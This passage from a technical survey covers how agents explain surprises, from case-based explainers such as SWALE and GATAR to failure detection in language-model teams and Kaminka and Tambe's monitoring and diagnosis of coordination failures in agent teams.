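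In the WorldAbduct method, the agent predicts the result of each action. After the run, a second agent looks for changes that no reply from the software explains, and guesses which earlier action caused them. A third agent then tests the guess by carrying out actions in a fresh copy of the environment. It can accept the guess as a rule, revise it or leave it unresolved. Only accepted rules go into the record that later runs use.

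Gao and colleagues count a task as a success only if the agent reaches the right result and every action obeys the policy. On a benchmark of office workflows, their system beat the strongest rival method by 5 to 15 percentage points across four language models. The system also checks actions against the policy and keeps a record of the current state, so this improvement does not measure the value of abduction alone.

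Experiments protect against the mistakes FoolMeTwice can make, because a false rule will usually fail when the agent tests it. However, the agent must be able to repeat the situation. A fresh copy of the software will change the equipment's priority every time, but the patrol robot cannot send member2 back to the starting point to see whether he leaves again.

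## Explaining a surprise by adapting a past case

An agent that cannot repeat a surprising situation may still have a record of a similar one. Suppose robot B finds the third-floor shelf empty one Monday morning. Its records include another Monday when no parcels came up because engineers were inspecting the lift. B can start from that explanation and check whether the lift is running, instead of checking every possible reason for the empty shelf.

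This is case-based reasoning, which *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents* (2025) divides into four steps: retrieve relevant cases, reuse their content on the new problem, revise the result where it does not fit, and retain the new problem and its solution as a new case. If B finds that the lift is under repair this time, it changes "inspection" to "repair" and stores the new episode with the old one.

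In *Creativity and Learning in a Case-Based Explainer*, Schank and Leake (1989) describe a six-part format for stored explanations called the explanation pattern. They illustrate the parts with the familiar idea that somebody was killed for the insurance money.

| Part of the pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| The surprise it explains | An untimely death |
| Conditions that make it probably valid | The death was untimely or the victim heavily insured, and the relatives did not love him or the beneficiary is a suspicious character |
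| Conditions that make it worth trying even if it does not fit directly | The victim was rich, or one of the same suspicions applies |
| A chain of beliefs leading to the surprise | The beneficiary dislikes the victim and wants money; the insurance makes the inheritance large; inheriting requires the victim's death; the beneficiary kills him |
| A rule of thumb for planning | Murder can bring in money and remove an enemy at the same time |
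| Past episodes it has explained | Deaths in films, Mafia killings |

An explanation from a past case is a chain of beliefs, so a program can revise it by keeping the links that fit the new event and replacing the others. The chain makes the event less surprising but does not prove that it had to happen.

### How SWALE explained the death of a racehorse

Swale, the best three-year-old racehorse of the 1984 season, died a few days after a major victory, and nobody ever discovered why. Schank, Leake and their colleagues at Yale named a program after him. SWALE takes stories in a formal notation, detects what is odd in them and explains it by adapting old explanations.

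The program has a standard sequence for a racehorse's life, in which the horse races for a few years, lives on a stud farm for a few more and then dies. Swale's death falls in the racing phase, so SWALE classifies it as a premature event. Premature events are one of 14 classes of surprise that the researchers derived from more than 170 examples.

SWALE uses the class to retrieve explanations of other premature deaths. One is that a vehicle ran over the animal, but this explanation fails because racehorses are closely supervised. The program then looks for unusual features of Swale and finds that he was in much better physical condition than racehorses in general. Searching for death combined with good condition leads it to the case of Jim Fixx, a runner who died when jogging overtaxed a hereditary heart defect.

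This explanation does not fit either, because joggers are normally human. But jogging matters in the old chain only because it means that Fixx was running, so SWALE searches for another habit of Swale's that involves running. Its memory contains two habits, racing and eating oats, and only racing involves running. The revised explanation is that racing made Swale run, and the exertion overtaxed his defective heart and killed him.

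Nothing in the story confirms the heart defect, so the program also looks for rival explanations. It retrieves an old wives' tale that too much sex is fatal. Racehorses do not breed until they retire, so SWALE changes the cause to thinking about sex and finds three ways this could lead to death. It rejects suicide from depression on the assumption that animals cannot anticipate effects they have never experienced, and an accident caused by distraction because of the close supervision. A heart attack from excitement remains possible, but SWALE accepts the explanation adapted from Fixx because Swale certainly raced, while the excitement is a guess.

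Before storing the new chain, the program compares it with the old one and replaces jogging and racing with a category that covers both, physical exertion. When it later processes the death of another racehorse, Last Chance Louie, a few weeks after the Kentucky Derby, it retrieves the generalised explanation first and applies it unchanged.

### Leake's argument for starting from cases

Many abduction programs work by backward chaining. They start with the fact to be explained, look for a rule that would produce it, then look for rules that would produce that rule's conditions, and so on until they reach known facts or acceptable assumptions. *Abduction, Experience, and Goals* (Leake, 1995) gives several reasons for starting from a past case instead.

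Rules about everyday life are never complete. A rule that a car starts when the driver turns the key has endless exceptions, including John McCarthy's example of a potato in the tailpipe. So a chain of such rules can make a conclusion plausible but cannot prove it. If the same chain explained a similar event before, it has been useful at least once, and the old case may reflect details that no rule mentions. For example, an explanation may hold only for cars with a certain engine layout. A program with no rule about engine layouts will still apply the explanation correctly if it reuses it only for very similar cars.

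Searching for an explanation also takes a lot of computation. The problem is NP-hard in general, which means no known method is fast on every large problem. A retrieved case gives the program a nearly finished chain, so it has to search only for repairs.

An explanation of a surprise has to answer both why the event happened and why the agent expected something else. In Leake's example, John breaks into a cash machine and nobody sees him. "The lights were broken" resolves the surprise for someone who was relying on the lights, but not for someone who knew the place was dark and expected a guard with night-vision goggles to see John. A backward-chaining program receives the same query in both situations. ACCEPTER, a successor to SWALE, files its explanations by the kind of expectation that failed, such as the expectation that a precaution would work, so it can retrieve explanations that address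 the mistaken expectation as well as the event.

Leake also assumes that the world is regular enough for similar events to have similar explanations, so a close resemblance to an explained case counts as evidence for adapting that case's explanation. He considers this more reliable than choosing the explanation with the fewest assumptions, because two ordinary assumptions may be more likely than one bizarre one.

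Different users need different explanations, so ACCEPTER can test each explanation against six uses, including prediction, repair and the assignment of blame. If information is missing, the program revises the part of the chain that needs it.

### Objections to the argument

Leake suggests that people could supply the first cases or that a program could build them by chaining. A program that builds a case this way must still search from scratch, although reusing the case many times may save enough work to make up for it. Revising a case also requires general knowledge: SWALE could replace jogging with racing only because it already knew that racing involves running. Leake's argument therefore supports using cases to guide a search through rules, but it does not show that cases can replace the rules. He also does not measure how much time the cases save.

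A past case can resemble the new one and still suggest the wrong explanation. An empty shelf on a Monday resembles the earlier inspection even if a thief has taken the parcels. Leake therefore compares the reasons why expectations failed instead of superficial details such as the day of the week. This helps only if the designer's categories separate the causes that matter. A broken lift and a theft could both belong to the category "expected object missing", so robot B would still have to check the lift.

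An explanation may also fit the past better than the present. SWALE's explanation of the first death included a heart defect that it had no evidence for and nobody ever confirmed. Once stored, this guess became the preferred explanation of the next death, Last Chance Louie's. Every reuse makes the pattern look better established, even if no vet has examined either horse. Recording whether anyone confirmed an explanation would reduce this risk.

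Leake also acknowledges that ACCEPTER does not take into account how close the leading candidates are in quality. Like DiscoverHistory, it can therefore settle too early on one of two equally good explanations.

### Choosing among several patterns

GATAR, an agent that controls a simulated underwater vehicle, uses probabilities to choose among explanations and then keeps checking its choice. It works in the same kind of mine-clearing simulation that Kondrakunta and colleagues used. The vehicle has orders to clear two areas, and any mine outside them is a discrepancy.

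*Case-Based Explanations and Goal Specific Resource Estimations* (Gogineni, Kondrakunta et al., 2020) describes GATAR's patterns as graphs with three kinds of node. The "explains" node is the surprising observation, the "pre-XP" nodes are other observations that must accompany it, and the "XP-asserted" nodes are the proposed causes. In one pattern, the explains node is the vehicle detecting a mine. The pre-XP nodes require the mine to be in a supposedly clear area where the vehicle has already found another. The XP-asserted nodes are that an enemy ship laid the mines and that they form a circle. GATAR retrieves a pattern if it can match the explains and pre-XP nodes to its observations, filling in variables such as the area.

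Several patterns often match. For each candidate explanation x and piece of evidence e, GATAR applies Bayes' rule,

P(x | e) = P(e | x) P(x) / P(e),

using prior probabilities supplied by experts. If there is no evidence yet, it takes the explanation with the highest prior. In one run, the vehicle found a single mine on its way to the shipping lane. The explanation that a fishing boat had laid it received a probability of 0.5, compared with 0.14 for a faulty sensor and 0.08 for a mine that had drifted with the tide.

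GATAR then adds the asserted nodes to its expectations. According to the pattern, a fishing boat lays only one mine, so when the vehicle found a second mine nearby, the agent abandoned this explanation and its goal of reporting the boat. It concluded that an aircraft had laid the mines, and therefore expected more of them in a straight line. Adding the nodes let the agent check its explanation against later observations, which SWALE did not do with its story about the heart defect.

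The first test of this method compared GATAR with an agent that chose at random from the same retrieved explanations. Both used a library of ten patterns written by experts. Nine ships had to cross the lane in three groups, and each result was the average of five runs with the same starting delay, which is how long the first group waited. When an aircraft had laid all the mines in lines, GATAR did better at every delay above 0.25 minutes of simulated time. It got all nine ships through with a delay of 1.25 minutes, whereas the random agent still lost ships at 2.5 minutes.

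In a second scenario, an enemy ship had laid some of the mines in a circle. GATAR first predicted that these mines would form a line, then changed its search when they did not fit one. It did better than the random agent at delays above 0.75 minutes and again saved every ship at 1.25 minutes. At the shortest delay, the random agent saved a ship by chance in some runs, while GATAR saved none.

Random choice is a weak baseline. Comparison with an agent that always chose the explanation with the highest prior would have shown how much the evidence added, and comparison with one that cleared every mine it met in the lane would have shown whether explanations were necessary at all.

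### From an explanation to a goal

Gogineni and colleagues derive up to three kinds of goal from an explanation. If an enemy ship laid the mines, GATAR can aim to remove the actor by catching the ship, remove the results of its action by clearing the mines, or avoid the problem by moving the freight ships to another route. A sensor fault leads to different goals, such as recalibrating or replacing the sensor.

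The vehicle has limited resources, so GATAR discards goals that need more than the vehicle has, keeps those with the highest priority and chooses the one that needs the fewest resources. It estimates the time needed to clear an area from the number of mines it expects to find there, and the time needed to catch an enemy from the distance and speed. The researchers wrote the functions for priority and resource use by hand.

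The experiment compared GATAR with an agent that chose its goals at random and one that formed no new goals. Each agent ran in ten scenarios with ten freight ships, at starting delays from 0 to 200 seconds. With no delay, about 17 per cent of the ships survived with every agent, because the vehicle had no time to clear mines. GATAR performed best of the three at the longer delays, with its best result at 150 seconds. The agent without new goals did not improve with delays beyond 100 seconds. The random agent did worse at 200 seconds than at 150, because it sometimes pursued the enemy while mines remained in the lane.

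This shows that a correct explanation can still lead to a bad decision if the agent chooses the wrong goal. However, GATAR and the random agent differed only in how they selected goals, so the gap between them does not measure the quality of the explanations.

### Recognising another agent's behaviour

GATAR explains mines by assuming an actor it may never see. When the other agent is visible, at least on radar, a past case can help classify its behaviour. *Case-Based Behavior Recognition in Beyond Visual Range Air Combat* (Borck, Karneeb and colleagues, 2015) presents a recogniser for an uncrewed aircraft that flies alongside a human pilot. The recogniser classifies each hostile aircraft as all-out aggressive, aggressive but careful of its own safety, passive, or oblivious of its opponents. A simulator then uses this classification to predict how the enemy will respond to the uncrewed aircraft's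 plan.

Each case contains features of the current situation, such as whether the enemy is closing in, and features that act as a memory, such as whether it has ever avoided an opponent. The similarity between a new situation q and a stored case c is

sim(q, c) = −α · (sum of weighted distances over N) / |N| − β · (sum of weighted distances over M) / |M|,

where N is the set of situation features, M is the set of memory features, and α and β add up to 1. The program takes the behaviour of the most similar case. Its confidence is the proportion of sufficiently similar cases that have the same behaviour, and it answers "unknown" if this is too low.

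Borck and colleagues ran 30 trials with two aircraft on each side and counted how often the recogniser was right while the behaviours could be told apart. It was right 55 per cent of the time with equal weight on the situation and the memory, and 50 per cent without the memory features. It also did better than a program that guessed at random every minute. The advantage of memory is tentative, because the researchers found the best weights by trying eleven settings on the same trials.

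The recogniser's accuracy increased with longer observation, then became erratic. A careful aircraft could stray into missile range while trying to escape, and the recogniser would classify it as all-out aggressive. It also could not recognise behaviours missing from its library.

An earlier design by the same group shows how sensitive the result can be to the definition of similarity. In *Case-Based Behavior Recognition to Facilitate Planning in Unmanned Air Vehicles*, Borck, Karneeb and colleagues describe an enemy that follows a friendly aircraft for ten seconds and then turns away. They write that the program would retrieve an all-out aggressive case instead of a passive one. The comparison ignores any feature that appears in only one of the two situations being compared, so the turn away does not count against the aggressive case. However, the printed formula would apparently favour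 the passive case, because it adds up distances only for shared features. The passive case shares almost nothing with the new situation except that the aircraft still has a weapon, which matches exactly, while the aggressive case shares more features but matches them less exactly. A better measure would also reward a case for how much it shares with the new situation.

### A robot that explains its own change of behaviour

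Sometimes a robot has to explain a surprise that it caused. *Trust-Guided Behavior Adaptation Using Case-Based Reasoning*, by Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha, describes a robot that estimates how much its human teammates trust it and changes its behaviour if the estimate is too low. It stores information about each change as a case, which makes later changes more efficient. But a teammate who sees the robot suddenly slow down may not know why.

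Floyd and Aha (2017) use the same cases to produce a short explanation of the change, so the robot needs no additional knowledge. In simulated scenarios, these explanations closely matched the operator's own assessment of the robot's behaviour. This is encouraging because an explanation drawn from the cases behind the change is less likely to be made up afterwards. However, agreement with the operator does not show that the explanations increase trust or help anyone predict what the robot will do next.

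### Cases compared with reconstruction

A program that reconstructs histories needs a description of every action and event that might matter, while a case library needs less. For example, GATAR can suggest that a tide moved a mine without any model of how water moves. But somebody has to write the pattern or explain a first example, and extensive revision requires much of the same knowledge as reconstruction.

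Retrieval should be faster when a close match exists, because the agent checks a few stored chains instead of building many new ones. But none of these papers compares the speed of a case-based system with that of a reconstruction program such as DiscoverHistory on the same surprises, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

The two approaches also fail differently when a surprise is new. If robot A gives its parcel to a visiting robot, reconstruction can find the explanation as long as its model allows robots to exchange parcels, even if none has done so in this building before. A fixed library like GATAR's contains no such pattern, so the agent may accept a familiar explanation that matches only a few observations. SWALE could perhaps adapt a case in which a person took the parcel. If the model doesn't allow exchanges either, reconstruction also fails, but because it must account for all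 the observations, it is more likely to reveal that the model is incomplete. An agent could try its cases first and reconstruct the history only when no case accounts for all the observations.

### Past failures of language-model teams

Teams of language models produce long written records of their work, called traces, and recent systems use old traces to explain new failures. *CORRECT* (2025) has a language model condense each annotated failure into a schema that lists its characteristic signs, the conditions that led to it, and rules for recognising similar errors. A schema is close to an explanation pattern, except that a model writes it from the trace. The system uses the schemas to look for errors in new runs without further training.

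Leake's assumption that similar problems recur seems reasonable for a team that does one kind of work. In *EAGER*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2026) sorted the failures of three such systems by hand and found only three types in each. In AutoGen-Code, 48 per cent of the failures were incorrect code, 34 per cent were mistakes in dividing up the task, and the rest came from reaching the limit on rounds. RCLAgent had neither of the first two problems, so a library of failures from one team may be of little use to another.

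Finding the right case is harder. Zhang and colleagues had RCLAgent answer nine questions five times each, and people confirmed that the five traces for each question were similar. They then tested two embedding models, which convert texts into lists of numbers that a program can compare. For a given trace, each model's ten closest matches included on average only 13.3 per cent of the true matches for one model and 22.2 per cent for the other. Picking ten of the other 44 traces at random would find about 23 per cent on average. Either ordinary text similarity is useless for these traces or something in the test was unusual, but 45 traces from one system are too few to tell which.

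EAGER therefore trains its own embedding model to place traces from reworded versions of the same question close together. Each time an agent finishes a piece of reasoning, EAGER compares that reasoning with stored failures of individual agents. At the end, it compares the whole trace with stored failures of the team. A match prompts the agent or the team to reconsider. Across the three systems, EAGER scored 74 to 86 per cent for detecting failures and 63 to 79 per cent for diagnosing them, on a measure that combines precision and recall. Detection took about five seconds.

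Zhang and colleagues call these results preliminary and do not test a rival detector on the same traces. Adding EAGER to RCLAgent increased the share of correct answers ranked first from 28.47 to 30.19 per cent, so many of the failures EAGER detected may have been hard to repair. A new kind of failure enters the library only after a user rejects the team's answer, a slower method diagnoses the trace, and an expert checks the diagnosis. EAGER can therefore miss the same failure repeatedly until someone notices that an answer is wrong.

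## Disagreement within a team

Comparing an agent's actions with what its teammates are doing at the time can reveal a failure that no case library contains. If one car in a convoy turns left and the others drive straight on, an onlooker knows that something is wrong without knowing where the convoy is going. Kaminka and Tambe (2000) developed this idea into a method for teams of programs in *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring*. The method checks whether agents maintain the relationships they should, such as a common heading or an agreed plan.

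A team plan is one that all members should carry out together. Kaminka and Tambe define a teamwork failure as a situation in which members are executing different team plans. For example, robot A may have abandoned a delivery that robot B is still waiting for. A team can fail to make progress without a teamwork failure, as when both robots are executing the same plan but waiting for a lift that nobody will ever repair.

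### Three helicopters

The method grew out of work in the late 1990s on simulated helicopter pilots for military training. A team of one scout and two attackers had to fly to a way-point (a fixed position on the route), where the attackers would land and the scout would fly ahead to look for the enemy. In one run, a sensor failed and one attacker did not register the way-point, so it flew on with the scout while the other attacker landed. In another run, the scout found the enemy and radioed the attackers to join it, but one did not receive the message and stayed behind indefinitely.

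Kaminka and Tambe collected dozens of similar reports from the pilots and from simulated footballers. In every case the agents did not notice the failure, because each one heard nothing to the contrary and assumed that the others were coordinating with it. People watching the simulation usually noticed at once. By a preliminary count, at least 30 per cent of the reported failures involved a broken relationship, so this method may not address many of the others.

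Constant radio contact would not have solved the problem, because messages are risky in hostile territory and take up capacity, and in some runs the radio had failed. The agents could watch each other instead, but none had time to observe every teammate and work out everything it might be doing. Kaminka and Tambe use the term "monitoring selectivity problem" for the question of how much monitoring an agent needs to do.

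### From behaviour to plans

Each pilot's plans form a tree, with "execute mission" at the top, team plans below it, and individual plans such as "just wait" below those. Four team plans matter here.

| Team plan | Attackers | Scout |
|---|---|---|
| F: fly the planned route | fly | flies |
| W: wait at the way-point | land | flies ahead |
| H: halt on orders from headquarters | land | lands |
| J: join the scout | fly | lands |

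The monitor compares each teammate's behaviour with the tree and marks every plan that fits. Suppose all three pilots have correctly switched to W. The scout is flying, so it could be executing F or W. The attackers are on the ground, so each of them could be executing W or H. The monitor then forms hypotheses about the team by choosing one possible plan for each agent. An outside observer has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 hypotheses. An attacker monitoring the team has four, because it knows its own plan.

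The monitor chooses among the hypotheses by calculating the coherence of each, which is the number of agents divided by the number of distinct plans.

| Scout | Monitoring attacker | Other attacker | Distinct plans | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | W | W | 1 | 3 |
| W | W | H | 2 | 3/2 |
| F | W | W | 2 | 3/2 |
| F | W | H | 3 | 1 |

The monitor selects the most coherent hypothesis and breaks ties at random. It uses coherence because the agents are trying to work together, so they should agree more often than they disagree. This is the same principle as preferring the diagnosis with the fewest faults.

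The monitor applies this procedure from the top of the tree down. All three agents are executing the mission, so it moves to the second level, where the best hypothesis is that all three are executing W. The plans below W are individual plans, which may differ between agents, so the monitor stops comparing and raises no alarm. It would have raised an alarm if the agents' team plans had differed at any level.

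In the run with the failed sensor, the attacker that flew on knows that it is executing F. Its teammate has landed, which fits W or H but not F. The flying attacker can therefore be certain that the two are executing different plans, even if it cannot tell which plan its teammate has adopted.

### From plans to beliefs

To explain the split, the monitor then infers each agent's beliefs, which are the statements it holds to be true or false, from the conditions attached to each plan. If an agent is still executing a plan, the monitor assumes the agent believes that none of the conditions for ending the plan are true. If an agent has just started a plan, the monitor assumes the agent believes that the conditions for starting the plan are true.

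Plan F ends when the pilot sees the enemy, detects the way-point or receives an order to halt. The flying attacker has not ended F, so its beliefs are

B₁ = {no way-point, no enemy, no halt order}.

Plan W starts when the pilot detects the way-point and ends when the scout's message arrives. If the monitor has correctly identified the landed attacker's plan as W, it infers

B₂ = {way-point, no message from scout}.

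The two sets of beliefs contradict each other only about the way-point, and this contradiction is the diagnosis. The other beliefs are about different things and do not conflict, so the monitor can ignore them. The flying attacker can now adopt its teammate's belief without discussion, which ends F and makes the attacker land, or it can negotiate with its teammate about whether they have reached the way-point.

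The contradiction does not show which agent is right. If the attacker on the ground had misread its sensor and landed too early, the diagnosis would be the same, and adopting its belief would spread the error. Quiet correction can also go wrong when both agents try it. Kaminka and Tambe warn in *I'm OK, You're OK, We're OK* that each agent may adopt the other's plan, so that they swap plans repeatedly or deadlock.

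The inference also becomes less certain as the number of conditions grows. If the old plan had T possible reasons for ending and the new one has P possible reasons for starting, the monitor may have to consider up to 2^T × 2^P sets of beliefs. It discards inconsistent sets and favors small ones. It must also detect a new plan as soon as it begins, because the conditions that started the plan may soon stop being true.

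*What is Wrong With Us?* (Kaminka and Tambe, 1998), the first account of the method, takes the idea of comparison from the psychologist Leon Festinger. In his theory, people who cannot judge their opinions and abilities objectively compare them with those of others, but do so less as the others become less similar. The pilots therefore compare themselves only with teammates. To diagnose a disagreement, an agent reasons backwards from a model of teamwork. One rule of the model is that members may abandon a shared goal only when they all believe that it is achieved, impossible or irrelevant. An agent that finds its teammates have abandoned a goal can infer that they believe one of these things.

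A related check compares agents' individual plans. In one run, a helicopter failed to process its orders and hovered over the base while the other two left. All three were executing the same team plan, so there was no teamwork failure. But the hovering pilot detected the problem by comparing its way of flying with that of a departing pilot in the same role. Kaminka and Tambe acknowledge that designers have to define what counts as similar for each new task, and that some of the differences the check finds are harmless.

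### What a single monitor detects

Kaminka and Tambe tested the method on every possible variation of the two helicopter failures. The first table shows the variations of the radio failure, with the scout as monitor. The letters give the actual plans of the first attacker, the second attacker and the scout.

| Plans | What happened | Do they disagree? | Scout's result | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
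| J, J, J | Nothing went wrong | no | no alarm | not needed |
| W, J, J | First attacker missed the message | yes | alarm | right |
| J, W, J | Second attacker missed the message | yes | alarm | right |
| W, W, J | The message reached neither attacker | yes | alarm | wrong |
| W, W, W | The scout never identified the enemy | no | no alarm | not attempted |

In the fourth case, both attackers stayed on the ground, which fits W and H equally well. The scout picked H at random, so it wrongly assumed the attackers were obeying an order to halt. The alarm was still correct, because neither W nor H matches the scout's own plan J. Throughout the tests, the diagnosis failed whenever the monitor had chosen the wrong plan for a teammate. Detection therefore needs much less accurate information than diagnosis.

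In the last case, all the teammates agree but the team is stuck. The scout keeps searching, possibly for an enemy that is not there, while the attackers wait for its message. Comparing teammates cannot reveal this problem, so the team also needs a monitor that checks progress, for example with a time limit. Comparison also misses any bad behaviour that all members of a group share.

The second table covers the missed way-point. It shows the first attacker's results under two selection rules, a preference for the most coherent hypothesis and a preference for the least coherent, and the scout's results under the first rule.

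| Plans | Do they disagree? | Attacker, most coherent | Attacker, least coherent | Scout, most coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W, W, W | no | no alarm | false alarm | no alarm |
| F, W, W | yes | alarm | alarm | alarm |
| W, F, W | yes | alarm | alarm | alarm |
| F, F, W | yes | missed | alarm | alarm |
| W, W, F | yes | missed | alarm | alarm |
| F, W, F | yes | alarm | alarm | alarm |
| W, F, F | yes | alarm | alarm | alarm |
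| F, F, F | no | no alarm | false alarm | no alarm |

The attacker misses two failures because the scout flies in both F and W, and so appears to be executing whichever plan the two attackers are executing. In the last row, all three have missed the way-point and fly on together, which is another shared failure that none of the rules can detect.

### Why one monitor cannot be both sound and complete

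A detector is sound if it raises alarms only for real failures, and complete if it raises an alarm for every real failure. The proofs assume that each agent's true plan is always among the plans the monitor considers possible, and that the team has no sub-teams with plans of their own.

Choosing the most coherent hypothesis is sound, meaning that the monitor raises an alarm only when the agents disagree. If all agents are executing the same plan P, the hypothesis (P, …, P) is on the monitor's list and has the highest possible coherence. The monitor therefore picks either this hypothesis or another in which all agents agree, so it raises no alarm.

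A monitor that chooses the least coherent hypothesis is complete, meaning it never misses a disagreement. If two agents are executing different plans, the true hypothesis contains a disagreement. The monitor chooses either that hypothesis or one at least as incoherent, so its choice also contains a disagreement and it raises an alarm.

No fixed rule based on coherence can both catch every failure and avoid all false alarms. Suppose the monitor is executing P₁ and its teammate behaves identically in P₁ and P₂. The monitor's list of hypotheses is then {(P₁, P₁), (P₁, P₂)} whether or not the teammate has switched to P₂, so a fixed rule picks the same hypothesis in both cases. Picking (P₁, P₁) misses the failure if the teammate has switched, and picking (P₁, P₂) raises a false alarm if it hasn't. A better way of ranking the same hypotheses would not help, because the monitor lacks the information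 to distinguish the two cases.

A single monitor can still reduce the uncertainty by using both rules. If they agree, the result is certain. Otherwise, the monitor has to check, for instance by sending a message. In the way-point cases, the least coherent hypothesis raises an alarm all eight times, so the monitor would have to check all eight, compared with only four when it uses both rules.

### Why a team that monitors itself can be both

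The scout detects the two failures that the attacker misses. An attacker behaves differently in F and W, so the scout can see that the attackers are not following the scout's plan. Kaminka and Tambe call an agent a key agent for two plans if observers can always tell from its behaviour which of the two it is executing. Formally, if M(b/P) is the set of plans that fit agent b's behaviour when it executes P, then b is a key agent for P₁ and P₂ when M(b/P₁) ∩ M(b/P₂) = ∅.

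Suppose that every pair of team plans has a key agent, and that every member watches the key agents and chooses the most coherent hypothesis. Then detection by the team as a whole is sound and complete. It is sound because no member raises a false alarm. To see that it is complete, suppose one agent is executing P₁ and another P₂, and let k be a key agent for these plans.

- If k is executing P₁, the agent executing P₂ sees that k's behaviour does not fit P₂ and raises an alarm.
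- If k is executing P₂, the agent executing P₁ raises an alarm for the same reason.
- If k is executing some third plan, its behaviour cannot fit both P₁ and P₂, because observers could then confuse the two. At least one of the other agents therefore sees a mismatch.

The helicopter team meets the condition. No two rows in the table of team plans are the same, so any two plans differ in what the attackers or the scout do. Kaminka and Tambe count all three pilots as key agents, which would mean that nobody saves any effort. But their proof seems to need only the scout and one attacker, since both attackers behave alike in every plan.

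The result guarantees only that some member will notice the disagreement. In the case F, F, W, that member is the scout, which has done nothing wrong and must still alert the others. Every member must also be able to see the key agents at all times, which Kaminka and Tambe recognise as a strong requirement. Robots A and B could not meet it because they spend much of their time on different floors.

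If two plans have no key agent, two agents following different plans may each believe that the other is following the same plan. Designers can look for such pairs of plans in advance and require a message at those points, so that agents use the radio only where they cannot detect the disagreement by observation.

### Watching the world instead of the team

Agents need less information about their teammates if they are good at observing the world for themselves. Kaminka and Tambe measured this with recordings of two simulated football teams that they had helped to build, one from 1997 and one from 1998. For each recording, they calculated how long a sub-team took on average to return to agreement after one player switched to a new plan. A game lasts 6,000 units of time, so this average can range from 0 (best) to 6,000 (worst).

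Letting the players exchange messages reduced the average from 57.5 to 6.81 for the 1997 defenders and from 12.99 to 3.98 for the 1998 defenders. Kaminka and Tambe attribute the smaller reduction for the 1998 defenders to their better knowledge of the field, which often let them choose the right plan without being told.

The scores of the games fit this explanation. Without messages, the 1997 team's average margin of defeat rose from 3.38 to 4.36 goals, which was statistically significant. The 1998 team's margin rose from 1.53 to 2.13, which was not. The researchers conclude that the designers could remove messages from the 1998 team relatively safely. This conclusion is generous, because the margin still grew by more than half a goal, and about 30 games under each condition may be too few to detect a difference of that size.

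### When agents should differ

Agreement between team members is sometimes a failure. In one plan, the helicopters hide behind a hill and take turns rising to shoot, so no two should do so at once. Here the monitor raises an alarm when it finds that members have the same plan, not when their plans differ, and the two selection rules swap properties. Choosing the most coherent hypothesis now gives complete detection, and choosing the least coherent gives sound detection. The result for key agents does not carry over, because it depends on members noticing differences.

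*Towards Model-Based Diagnosis of Coordination Failures* (Kalech and Kaminka, 2005) puts both kinds of relationship into one model. An agreement constraint between two agents' actions requires that both actions be performed or neither. A mutual-exclusion constraint forbids the agents from performing both at once. In the paper's rescue example, two scout robots must search at the same time and stop at the same time, and a paramedic robot must not treat a casualty while they are searching.

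Messages and sensor readings are deliberately left out of the model, because a monitor that never saw a message cannot detect that a broken radio failed to receive it. The monitor sees only each agent's action and assumes that normal agents satisfy the constraints. If the actions break a constraint, at least one of the two agents involved must be abnormal.

### Finding out who is abnormal

Kalech and Kaminka illustrate the problem with six agents, A1 to A6, each of which must choose action 1 or action 2. With only two actions, their constraints amount to the following rules:

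- A1 must choose differently from A2 and A6.
- A2 must choose differently from A3 and A5.
- A2 and A6 must choose the same action, and so must A3 and A5.
- A1 and A4 must not both choose action 1.
- A3 and A4 must not both choose action 2.

All six agents choose action 1. This breaks the rules for five pairs: A1–A2, A1–A4, A1–A6, A2–A3 and A2–A5. A diagnosis has to include at least one agent from each pair and should include no unnecessary agents. Three sets meet these conditions: {A1, A2}, {A1, A3, A5} and {A2, A4, A6}.

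Changing only the actions of A1 and A2 cannot satisfy every constraint, even though they form the smallest set and so look like the best explanation. If both change to action 2, they still choose the same action, which the first rule forbids. Labelling them abnormal removes the contradiction only because the constraints do not apply to abnormal agents. Kalech and Kaminka therefore define a stricter kind of diagnosis, in which the abnormal agents must have other actions available that would satisfy every constraint. The six agents have only two permitted combinations of actions.

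| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | A5 | A6 | Agents that must change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Permitted | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | A1, A3, A5 |
| Permitted | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | A2, A4, A6 |

Both remaining diagnoses implicate three agents, and the observations give no reason to prefer either one. A diagnosis identifies agents whose choices are incompatible, which is different from finding a faulty action within a joint plan.

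Diagnosis becomes hard to compute as teams grow. If each agent is a point and each broken constraint is a line between two points, a diagnosis is a set of points that touches every line, called a vertex cover. Any pattern of points and lines can arise from broken constraints, so finding the smallest diagnosis is as hard as finding the smallest vertex cover, which is NP-hard. The simple method tries all sets of one agent, then all sets of two, and so on. There are 64 possible sets for six agents and more than a billion for thirty. The stricter diagnosis requires a search for all permitted combinations of actions, which is also NP-hard.

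Several agents can share the work of diagnosis, so that the team doesn't depend on a single agent that might fail. *Diagnosis of Multi-Robot Coordination Failures Using Distributed CSP Algorithms* (Kalech et al., 2006) reports tests of such methods on simulated and real Sony Aibo robot dogs. Methods that needed less computation generally gave worse diagnoses. One exception was a systematic search, which was faster than random local search and gave better diagnoses.

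A team has two reasons to diagnose a failure before making a new plan. The agent that caused the failure may not be the one that detected it, and may not know that it needs to change. The failure is also likely to return if its cause remains. Raising an alarm and replanning without a diagnosis would save effort, and Kalech (2007), in *Diagnosing Coordination Faults in Multi-Agent Systems*, accepts that this may be better for a short while in a fast game such as football.

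### Asking fewer questions

When agents can communicate during the diagnosis, they can find contradictions by comparing their beliefs. *Coordination Diagnostic Algorithms for Teams of Situated Agents* (Kalech and Kaminka, 2008) starts from two methods. In reporting, every agent sends all its beliefs to one diagnosing agent. In querying, the diagnosing agent first works out what the others may believe from their behaviour, then asks only about what remains uncertain. Suppose an agent is following a plan that requires p or q to be true. If it answers that q is false, it must believe p, so the diagnosing agent does not need to ask about p.

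In the helicopter simulation, with fewer than 20 agents, querying took 30 messages and reporting took 70. With about 150 agents, querying took 160 messages, about 65 per cent fewer than the 460 for reporting. However, querying takes more computing time, because the number of possible combinations of beliefs grows exponentially.

Kalech and Kaminka tried three ways of reducing the work. The diagnosing agent can ask each agent directly which plan it is executing. It can limit its questions to statements on which the plans of both agents depend, since only these can explain the disagreement. It can also group agents that have the same role and plan, and question one representative of each group. In their example, seven agents fall into three groups, so the diagnosing agent compares three pairs instead of 21.

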